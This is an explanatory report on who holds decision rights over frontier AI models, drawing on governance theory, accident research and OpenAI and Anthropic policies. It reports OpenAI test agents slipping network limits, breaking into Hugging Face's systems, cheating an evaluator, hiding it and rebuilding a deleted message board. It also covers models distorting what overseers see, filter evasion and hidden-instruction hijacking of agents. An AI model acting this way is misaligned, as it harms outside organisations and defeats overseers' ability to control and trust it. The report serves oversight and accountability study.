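# Who decides and who answers in frontier AI development: pauses, releases, safeguards and later review

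## The decisions in a model's life and what it means to hold the right to make them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft a contract, write software, answer a medical question and, if its maker allows it, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company makes most of the important decisions about its own models, including whether to train them, who may use them, what protections to put around them and when to withdraw them. Many of the people affected by these decisions don't work at the company. The governance of frontier AI is largely about who has the power to make each decision, who can block it and who has to answer for it afterwards.

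Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they build, and whether they will hold the model back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed in advance. Amodei has an interest in this claim, because his case for Anthropic's existence rests on it. But a reader can doubt that Anthropic chooses well and still accept that developers' choices affect the risk, which makes it important who makes those choices.

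### From the first training run to withdrawal

Training gives a model its abilities. Developers run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units when the network makes mistakes. These connection strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computer chips can run the model, even without the company's permission. Training begins with a long stage on broad data, called pretraining, followed by post-training, which refines what the model can do and how it behaves. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

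Whether and when to start such a run is therefore a major decision, made long before there is a product. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). A company can also halt training already under way. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach had forced OpenAI to do so. A pause can apply to training, internal use or release, so the term is unclear unless the stage is specified.

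Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not anyone outside ever gets it. It can begin long before any customer uses the model, and the decision is easy to miss because it needs no launch or announcement. A model can harm outsiders even at this stage, as the breach that alarmed Altman showed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, recounts the episode. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that act on a computer with little human direction) in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

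A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does about them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A framework usually relies on a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger protection or a new decision. For example, if tests show that a model can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, the company must have protections of a certain strength in place before it goes on. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies commit to pausing development or deployment if they cannot meet such a requirement, until they can. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and the requirement extends to internal deployment.

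Releasing a model can mean several different things. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and offer access through an app or a programming interface, either to a few vetted customers or to everyone. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. With a hosted model, the company can watch for misuse and later restrict or withdraw access. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where no one is monitoring.

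A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model. One common kind is the misuse filter, software that checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks exchanges that look like help with something seriously dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. So the company has to keep deciding whether to adjust the filter, tightening it when someone finds a new trick and loosening it when it blocks legitimate chemists. Each change alters the risk from the model, even though its weights stay the same. The last decision is whether to withdraw a hosted model by restricting access again or switching it off, which can harm businesses built on it.

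Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against looking only at a model's release. They write that the release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, may have made it all but inevitable. They also observe that if nobody can reverse a decision, any control over it has to come before it is made.

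### What a decision right is

The economists Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, defined a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action". On their account, to have power is to make decisions that take effect. They use "right" in no moral sense, so a person can hold a decision right that they should not have. Decision rights can also be divided. In their example, a machine operator may run and maintain a machine but may not sell it and keep the money. Similarly, a safety team might have full say over which tests to run on a model but no say over its launch date.

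Jensen and Meckling's definition covers both deciding on an action and carrying it out. For a frontier model it helps to separate the two, because the engineer who switches a model on is seldom the person who chose to do so. Several other roles are also easy to confuse with deciding. One person may supply evidence, such as test results, and another may give advice, which the decider is free to ignore. Someone may have to approve a release before it can happen. Someone else may hold a veto, which lets them stop a choice that another person has made or proposed, but the choice goes ahead if they say nothing. Neither the power to approve nor the power to veto alone lets its holder propose an alternative.

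If a person objects to a release that everyone else wants and the model goes out anyway, that person is an adviser, whatever their job title. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch, the launch team asks every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket without anyone having to win an argument. Published safety frameworks seldom make clear who can stop a release in this way. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies whose documents they graded used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A company may have clearer internal rules than it publishes, but an outsider cannot tell.

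Jensen and Meckling base their answer to who should hold a decision right on the fact that some knowledge is hard to pass on. An engineer who has spent three weeks probing a model knows things about it that no summary will convey. The company can use reports and briefings to inform whoever holds the right, or it can give the right to the person who has the knowledge. Moving the right is often easier, but it creates a control problem, because the people who know most about a project tend to want it to go ahead.

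### Four steps, and two pairs of hands

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, offered a way to handle that problem. They divided a decision into four steps:

- **initiation**, drawing up a proposal
- **ratification**, choosing which proposals go ahead
- **implementation**, carrying out what someone has ratified
- **monitoring**, measuring how the people who acted performed and rewarding them accordingly

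Monitoring in their sense is about people. Software that tracks how customers use a model is a safeguard, though it may give the monitors useful information.

The same people usually handle initiation and implementation because they know the work, and Fama and Jensen call this pair decision management. Ratification and monitoring together make up decision control. Their central claim is that an organisation should keep management and control in different hands whenever the managers do not bear a major share of the financial effects of what they decide. Such managers have some reason to favour projects that suit themselves, and little prevents them from doing so if they also approve their own proposals and assess their own results. Auditors apply the same idea to routine tasks, where the clerk who sends out the bills should not also receive or record the payments. One person can manage some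 decisions and control others, so long as nobody has exclusive management and control of the same decision. Fama and Jensen put a board of directors at the top of the structure, with the power to ratify and monitor important decisions and to hire, fire and pay the top managers.

They allowed an exception for small firms run by their owners. The owners risk their own money when they make decisions, and separating the steps would cost more than it saved.

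Fama and Jensen's theory needs to be applied to frontier AI with care. It explains why certain kinds of organisation survive in business, and the boards it describes protect investors, who chose to take part. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack made no such choice. Their reason for separating the steps is stronger here, because the deciders bear even less of the possible damage than an ordinary manager does. But their remedy is weaker, because a board that protects shareholders from managers does not necessarily protect anyone else. Their exception for deciders who own the company also no longer holds, since a founder who owned every share of an AI company would bear all of its losses but only a small fraction of the harm from a catastrophic release.

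### Answering for a decision

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision, and accountability adds the possibility of consequences. This distinction follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government that describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor has to explain its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars had disagreed over whether the possibility of consequences belonged in the definition. Bovens included it because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. An actor can be accountable without ever facing a sanction, and the consequences can be informal, such as a ruined public reputation.

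By this standard, a company that posts a long safety report on its website has been transparent, which is useful but does not make it accountable. Accountability begins when a particular body can question the company about the report and the company has something to lose if it answers poorly. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point about records of who decided what, which on their own provide only answerability. Bovens also treats accountability as mainly retrospective, although the prospect of having to explain themselves can make people more careful beforehand. A forum with a veto can block a decision as well as judge it, but one that can only punish must wait until after the decision, which is a poor fit for released weights because nobody can recall them.

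### Authority on paper and authority in practice

A person can hold the right to make a decision while someone else effectively makes it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their mathematical model, a superior has probability *E* of learning enough to judge the possible projects, and a subordinate has probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate therefore makes the real choice with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

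If an executive investigates one proposal in five well enough to judge it (*E* = 0.2) and a team does so nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9), the team makes the real choice 72% of the time, while the executive keeps all of the formal authority. Too many proposals or too little time lower *E* further. Raising *E* gives the team less reason to investigate, because it expects the executive to overrule it more often. Approving a proposal without investigating it is sensible in the model because Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's preferred project also benefits the superior somewhat. That need not be true of a release. The launch a product team most wants could be one that the chief executive would have refused if she had read the test results.

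Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a person needs information, independence and time, as well as authority, to say no. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in this diagnosis, but the OpenAI episode supports it. Engineers there saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. For those two months, anyone with the authority to stop the tests lacked the reason to use it. Independence means at least that the objector's pay and promotion do not depend on the launch, but it can conflict with the need for information. Fama and Jensen expected a company's own managers to be the most influential members of its board because they know the business. Outside directors are freer to object but have less information.

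### An invented release

Suppose a company called Marlpit has trained a model and wants to sell it. Marlpit's safety framework sets a capability threshold for biology. If a model can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, the company may release it only behind a misuse filter that stops at least 95% of the attacks in a fixed test. The new model crosses the threshold, and its filter stops 97% of the attacks.

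| Who | What they do | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Head of product | Proposes a hosted release to all paying customers on 1 March | Initiation |
| Testing team | Reports the threshold result and the 97% | Supplies evidence |
| Outside biologist | Recommends vetted laboratories only | Advises |
| Chief executive | Chooses the general release | Ratification; holds the decision right |
| Head of safety | May stop the release within 48 hours of that choice | Veto |
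| Product engineers | Wait out the 48 hours, then switch the model on | Implementation |
| Board risk committee | Reviews the first 30 days, questions the chief executive, can cut her pay or dismiss her | Monitoring; holds her accountable |

If users make 2,000 dangerous attempts in a month, and the real attempts are about as clever as the test ones, 60 get through. This is the residual risk, which remains after safeguards are in place. The framework allows the chief executive to release the model but leaves her to decide whether 60 is tolerable. Before the engineers act, she signs a decision record, a written account of the evidence, the biologist's objection, her reasons for overriding it and the date when she will review the decision.

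On paper this is a sound arrangement, but small changes would ruin it. If the head of product also ratifies releases, one person both manages and controls the decision, and the biologist's advice goes to someone who has already promised customers a date. The head of safety can't use her veto in practice if the test results reach her in the forty-seventh hour, or if her bonus depends on a March launch. If the committee loses its power over the chief executive's pay and job, and no other consequence replaces it, the chief executive is still answerable because she has to explain herself, but she is no longer accountable.

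Suppose the chief executive publishes the weights instead. On day 30 the committee learns that people are sharing copies of the model with the safeguards removed. It can question or dismiss her, but it cannot get the model back. The head of safety was the last person who could have prevented this, during the 48 hours before the upload.

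## Is safety a property of a model or something an organisation keeps doing?

Marlpit's chief executive approved a release because the misuse filter had stopped 97% of the attacks in a pre-launch test, which used the attacks testers knew about then. She can keep relying on that one result if safety is a fixed property of a model, like the melting point of a metal. Many safety researchers think safety lasts only as long as someone keeps working to maintain it.

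Fearnley and Habli (2025) explain in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that safety scientists usually define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. They add that safety depends on the context in which a system operates.

1. How much harm a model causes depends on its weights, but also on who uses it, what tools it can operate, who has access, how well potential victims defend themselves, and whether anyone is watching.
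2. These conditions change after release, even if nobody touches the weights.
3. A verdict that a model is safe therefore holds only for the conditions its authors assumed, and it expires when those conditions change.
4. Someone must keep checking the conditions, and must either renew the verdict or change something so that it holds again.

If safety is something an organisation keeps doing, a company can lose it by doing nothing. Few people would dispute that conditions matter and change. They disagree about hazards that stay with a model wherever it is used, and about whether organisations are good at checking that a model is still safe.

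### What accident researchers found

The argument predates modern AI. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, pointed out that nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve. An engineer can measure the valve's reliability, the probability that it does what its specification requires, but the plant's safety depends on how the valve interacts with everything else.

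Leveson illustrates the difference between reliability and safety with an accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had built its computer to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving every control as it was. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water at a trickle. The reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air, although every part had worked as specified. Marlpit's 97% likewise measures the reliability of the filter, and the safety of the release depends on much else.

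Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a manager, an operator or a program, acts on a process based on its picture of that process, and uses feedback to correct the picture. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson writes that accidents usually follow a change in a system or its surroundings, and recommends that designers write down the assumptions behind their safety case so that someone can monitor them.

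Rasmussen, who worked on industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that workers look for easier ways to do a job while managers press for cheaper ones, so practice drifts towards the boundary of safe operation. Layers of protection hide the drift, because if one person skips a check and the other checks hold, nothing happens and nobody learns that the safety margin has shrunk. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge, the people responsible for its equipment, cargo, passengers and timetable had each tried to save costs in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while someone keeps up the pressure.

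Rasmussen drew heavily on accidents. Companies that cut the same corners without having an accident leave no court reports, so we can't use this evidence to estimate how often drift ends in disaster. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift from the pressures he described. This suggests that the mechanism is coherent, but it doesn't show how common it is.

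The best-documented case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had let hot gas escape from a booster rocket. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at liftoff. A presidential commission's report suggested that managers had broken rules to stay on schedule.

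The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the Challenger disaster as an example of misconduct, but abandoned that idea when she found that the apparent rule violations complied with NASA's rules. Her investigation, described in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. The shuttle's seals had been damaged on earlier flights. Each time, engineers studied the damage, made a repair or adjustment, and judged the risk acceptable, until damage that had once been alarming became routine. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". The same pattern recurred with the foam that broke off the fuel tank and fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Vaughan quotes the programme manager as saying "We were comfortable with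 it" about the foam, days after that accident.

Other researchers studied organisations that face danger every day but seldom have disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) write in *Managing the Unexpected* that staff in these "high reliability organizations" habitually treat small failures as signs of wider problems, distrust simple explanations, watch front-line work closely, prepare to recover from mistakes, and defer to expertise over seniority.

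Weick and Sutcliffe's main example of failure shows how an assessment can go out of date. In May 2000, a crew in New Mexico lit a fire to clear 300 acres of hazardous undergrowth. The planners had rated the burn's complexity weeks earlier, using the wrong scale, and nobody redid the rating on the day, probably because the policy didn't require it. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and destroyed 235 homes.

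It is doubtful how far the good examples apply to AI. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object that the organisations in these studies ran stable technology that their staff understood almost completely, and that most existed mainly to keep people safe. Air traffic control had barely changed in 30 years. The shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved. A frontier developer has more in common with the shuttle programme, because it has a new model every few months and a product to sell. The habits of the organisations studied may still help, but nobody has shown that they are enough under those conditions.

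### The case applied to AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar case about AI in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They take the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email looks ordinary, and the malicious part is on the linked page, which the model writing the email has no access to. The only way to make a model refuse all phishing is therefore to make it refuse to write emails. Disinformation works similarly, because someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

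Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners. They also see an advantage in hosting a model, because the developer can review hundreds of requests from one account, which gives it far more information than the model has from a single request. Since any model can be misused, they want attack tests to give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

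Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual abuse images of children, are harmful however they are used.

Some of their evidence is now out of date, as their own reasoning suggests it would be. They reported in 2024 that open models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, the automated detection of software flaws. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems, and that Anthropic, searching about 141,000 of its own test transcripts, eventually found four incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Those models were hosted, not open, but a 2024 finding of low risk needs redoing now that models can do this.

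### One set of weights in three settings

Suppose Marlpit's model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, and 2,000 people a month try to use it that way. The figures are invented, and the model's weights stay the same throughout the example.

Marlpit first offers the model in a chat window. The filter stops 97% of the attempts, so 60 people get an answer. They receive only text and have to carry out each step themselves, which one in 20 manages. Hospitals' defences stop two-thirds of the resulting attacks, so about one a month succeeds.

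Marlpit then lets the model run programs and use the internet. The same 60 people get past the filter, but half of them now launch a real attack because the model carries out most of the steps. Finally, Marlpit publishes the weights. The filter ran on Marlpit's servers, so the download doesn't include it, and people connect the model to their own tools.

| Setting | Get past the filter | Launch a real attack | Succeed | Who can still act |
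|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | 60 | 3 | 1 | Marlpit (filter, accounts); hospitals |
| Tools and network access | 60 | 30 | 10 | Marlpit (filter, accounts, tools); businesses using the agent; hospitals |
| Published weights | 2,000 | 1,000 | 333 | Companies hosting copies; hospitals |

The police can pursue attackers in all three settings, but after publication they can't ask Marlpit for its logs.

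The number of successful attacks can also change within a setting. If a new way around the filter spreads and the filter stops only 90% of attempts, the agent's successful attacks rise from ten a month to about 33, although Marlpit has changed nothing. If instead the hospitals improve their defences until only one attack in 30 gets through, the number falls from ten to about three. Once the weights are public, better hospital defences still help, but a better filter on Marlpit's servers does not. The figure of 333 also overstates what publication adds if an equally capable model is already free to download, because many of those attacks would have happened anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk that publication adds the marginal risk.

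Tools bring another danger, which the table leaves out. A web page may contain hidden instructions, and an agent that holds a customer's passwords may follow them even though its user meant no harm. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* (2026), an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, notes that such hijacking is possible only once a model is in an application with real permissions. Testing the weights alone would not reveal it. Supervisors also have less time to intervene. An agent that acts every five seconds can take 720 actions between hourly checks.

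### Hazards that travel with the weights

The example also shows why the model itself matters. If Marlpit had kept the knowledge of how to attack networks out of the model, the number of successful attacks would have fallen in all three settings, including the one where Marlpit can no longer do anything else. This is consistent with the process argument, in which the weights are one cause among several. But dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model guaranteed never to help a bioterrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

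Misaligned goals are a harder case because a misaligned model may do harm even when its user is honest. In the OpenAI episode, no human directed the agents' individual steps. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and after OpenAI wiped their message board, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

Rasmussen warned that no control system "will perform better than its measuring channel". Unlike a valve, a model may behave differently when it is being inspected. If it can distort what its overseers see, a company could conscientiously reassess the model's safety every month and be wrong every time.

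One reply is that even here the danger depends on more than the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control during internal deployment as a state where people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt what the AI is doing. By that definition, bad goals in the weights are not enough, because people must also have lost reliable control. Restricted access and logs that the agent can't edit make that loss less likely.

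This is a reasonable answer for models whose misbehaviour people can still detect, but it gets weaker as models improve. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a warning from a UN scientific panel that today's safeguards may fail once systems can understand and plan around them. The goals of a model that capable would matter more than any routine the company set up around it. The most important decisions would come earlier, when the company chooses how to train the model and whether to run it at all.

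A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its means of acting on a later verdict about the model's safety. Narayanan and Kapoor would have others take on much of the work. They want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to have to monitor and report misuse, and they want stronger defences for the targets of attacks. They admit that those defences place a great burden on the rest of society, and a rule for hosts would miss someone running a private copy at home. So before publishing the weights, a developer has to ask whether the model would be tolerable in conditions much worse than today's. Some models will pass that test, but a good result under present conditions isn't enough to show that a model would.

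### When checking becomes a ritual

If safety depends on an organisation's continuing work, it matters whether the organisation actually does that work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. They then decouple those structures from their everyday activities and rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection and evaluation. An AI company under public pressure to look responsible could plausibly do the same, with a safety framework, a review committee and regular reports that have little effect on its launches.

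Leveson cites two cases from older industries. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, investigators concluded that its safety assessment had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. Before an explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, company audits had identified serious risks, but nobody had acted on them. AI developers face a similar temptation, because a company that looks hard for ways to misuse its model may find one it can't prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead the tests for misuse.

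Vaughan's findings are more troubling, because the NASA engineers were sincere. They kept reviewing the seals, but each time they judged the damage acceptable, it became easier to do so again, and the risk grew through these repeated approvals.

Leveson's advice to record assumptions offers some protection. Suppose Marlpit writes down before launch that its verdict assumes 2,000 attempts a month, a filter that stops 97% of them, and no access to tools. A reviewer who later finds the filter stopping 90% has to compare that with the original 97%, not with last month's 91%. The company can still relax the limit, but it has to do so knowingly. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop. Outsiders could ask these questions too. A company with no examples may have been lucky, but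 it has given outsiders little reason to believe its process works.

A single certificate issued at launch can be just as ceremonial, so the risk of ritual is no argument for going back to one.

### What follows for who should decide

The process argument, that safety takes continuing work, does not imply that the developer should judge its own model. People easily make that inference, and companies benefit when they do. In the example, Marlpit controls the filter and the tools, its business customers control what the agent may touch, and the hospitals control their own defences. Whoever renews the verdict needs the power to change some of these things or to make others change them, because otherwise they can only record that safety is getting worse.

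Accident researchers disagree about how far down an organisation power over safety decisions should go. Weick and Sutcliffe favour letting decisions move to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. During the New Mexico fire, the man in charge on the mountain asked for a fresh crew at three in the morning, and a dispatcher made him wait until a supervisor arrived at seven. Leveson stresses that people can hardly judge whether their own decisions are safe when that depends on what other departments are doing, which was the problem at Zeebrugge.

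These positions are compatible if halting a system requires different knowledge from approving it. An engineer who sees an agent probing a stranger's network knows enough to halt the agent. Declaring it safe requires knowing about the filter, the customers and the likely targets, and no single engineer is likely to know all of that. This is a reason to let more people halt a system than approve it, even though some stoppages will be unnecessary.

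Technical knowledge also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) argues that this is a social question, and that the people affected, or representatives they trust, should help answer it. Marlpit's engineers may be the best people to estimate that giving the model tools will lead to ten successful attacks a month instead of one, but they have no special authority to decide that the hospitals should accept the nine additional attacks.

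## Assigning each decision to a named person or body

Nobody can judge whether the right people control a frontier model without knowing who controls it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish a governance map, which lists who holds each power, who can override them, and which body must be told when that happens. A developer can publish one without waiting for a law to require it or for its rivals to do the same. Outsiders can also try to draw one from company documents, and they often learn the most from the parts they can't fill in.

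### How to draw a map of powers

It helps to start from decisions, because an organisation chart only shows who reports to whom. The list runs from the first training run to withdrawal, and should include less visible choices such as giving an agent network access, loosening a filter and reopening an earlier decision. The mapmaker then writes down, for each one:

1. who supplies the evidence
2. who challenges the proposal before anyone decides
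3. who decides
4. who can veto or reverse the decision
5. who stands in for each of these people when they are absent

The next step is to check for conflicts of interest, such as a challenger whose pay depends on the person they are supposed to challenge. Gaps are equally important to find, whether a space is blank or two people share a decision with no rule for settling disagreements.

Suppose one of Marlpit's agents starts probing a stranger's network at two in the morning. Only the chief executive may switch it off, and she is on a twelve-hour flight. If the agent acts every five seconds and nobody stops it, it will take 8,640 actions before she lands. In her absence, the decision passes to the head of product, who has promised the agent to customers. Nobody notices this conflict of interest while the chief executive is in the office. Marlpit could fix both problems by letting the engineer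 on duty halt the agent and the head of safety keep it halted until the chief executive lands.

The role of challenger is the easiest to leave unassigned, because work goes faster without one. For about four centuries, the Catholic Church employed a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. In 1983 it stripped the office of its power, so objecting was no longer anyone's job. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that John Paul II canonised more saints than the popes of the previous five centuries combined, though this may be simply because he wanted more saints.

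The map should include agents too, since an agent can keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. The survey's sponsor sells tools for controlling agents, so the figure is rough.

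### OpenAI: an advisory group and a committee that can halt releases

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, staff compile test results into a capabilities report and describe the planned protections in a safeguards report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that assesses the residual risk and recommends what to do. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, then decides, and the group has no veto. Stelling and colleagues, who graded this version, gave the group 90% as an advisory committee but only 50% for its ability to challenge management, because the leadership can also decide without it.

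The board has more power. Its Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for written commitments. Under those commitments, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can require protective measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, then the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board but not sit on it. On safety questions, the company's directors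 must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee's veto is formally strong, because the committee does not have to show that anyone broke a rule. But the commitments allowed most of the foundation's directors to sit on the company's board as well. They required only two directors who did not, and gave the foundation a year to reach that number. A director who sits on both boards may have to halt a product they helped plan.

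The committee's explicit power to halt covers releases, and there was no release to stop when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The committee also oversees development and might have ordered other measures, but only if it had learned in time what the agents were doing.

### When OpenAI's board used its power

In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to use a much larger power, the power to dismiss the chief executive, and failed. At the time, the nonprofit's six directors controlled the company, and investors had no vote. On Friday 17 November, four of the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president.

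The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Altman had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

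A law firm's review for the new board later found that the directors had acted within their discretion in removing Altman, although his conduct did not require it. Their formal authority failed because they depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates gain real authority by knowing more than their superior, but OpenAI's staff gained it because they could leave together for a company with the money and computers to employ them. Many also had shares to sell in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

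The directors made their position worse by explaining the dismissal in a few vague sentences and by not lining up a successor who would stay on their side. They may also have known too little for years about what the company was doing. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

The episode did not test a power to stop a dangerous model, because the law firm found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Halting one release is also easier for employees to accept than losing their chief executive. Some of the staff believed they were correcting a bad decision, and they had little reason to think otherwise because the board explained so little. But a halt that put a year's revenue at risk could meet the same resistance. A map of powers should therefore include a column for the people whose cooperation each decision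 needs.

### Anthropic: who decides about models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's safety framework. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on a web page updated on 2 December. The policy's main decision document is the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report assesses the company's overall risk and gives its reasons for proceeding.

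Staff experts draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic usually also asks outside experts for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors.

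The report needs approval from both the board and the trust only when a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, the developer argues that its model adds relatively little danger, given the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Almost any developer can say that its rivals are worse, so it makes sense to require someone else's approval for this argument. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so one of the two people the rule restrains may decide whether it applies.

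The approval also applies to a report, not a release. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of the risks, but neither the board nor the trust has to approve it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI on the version that dropped an earlier commitment to pause, Williams and Freund suggested requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level. They thought this would add little burden, but version 3.4 contains no such rule.

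Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions about models, oversees the resources for safety work and receives reports of violations. Stelling and colleagues, grading an earlier version, could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them, and this is still unclear in version 3.4. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can probably stand up to a chief executive better than an ordinary employee can, but also has a larger stake in the company's success. The policy has no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, and its governance section names no stand-in for either.

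The trust gained some influence over the evidence in April, when Anthropic (2026) issued version 3.2, which lets the trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude is a poor choice of challenger, since it has no job or reputation to lose by staying quiet and the report is partly about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted, though a model may well find errors that people missed.

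### Anthropic: who can replace the deciders

The trust's main power is over people. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed on 26 October in order to sell shares to the public, sets out who elects the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two special shares:

- The trust holds one, which elects a majority of the board, four of the seven seats. The trust has five places, one of them vacant. The four trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve.
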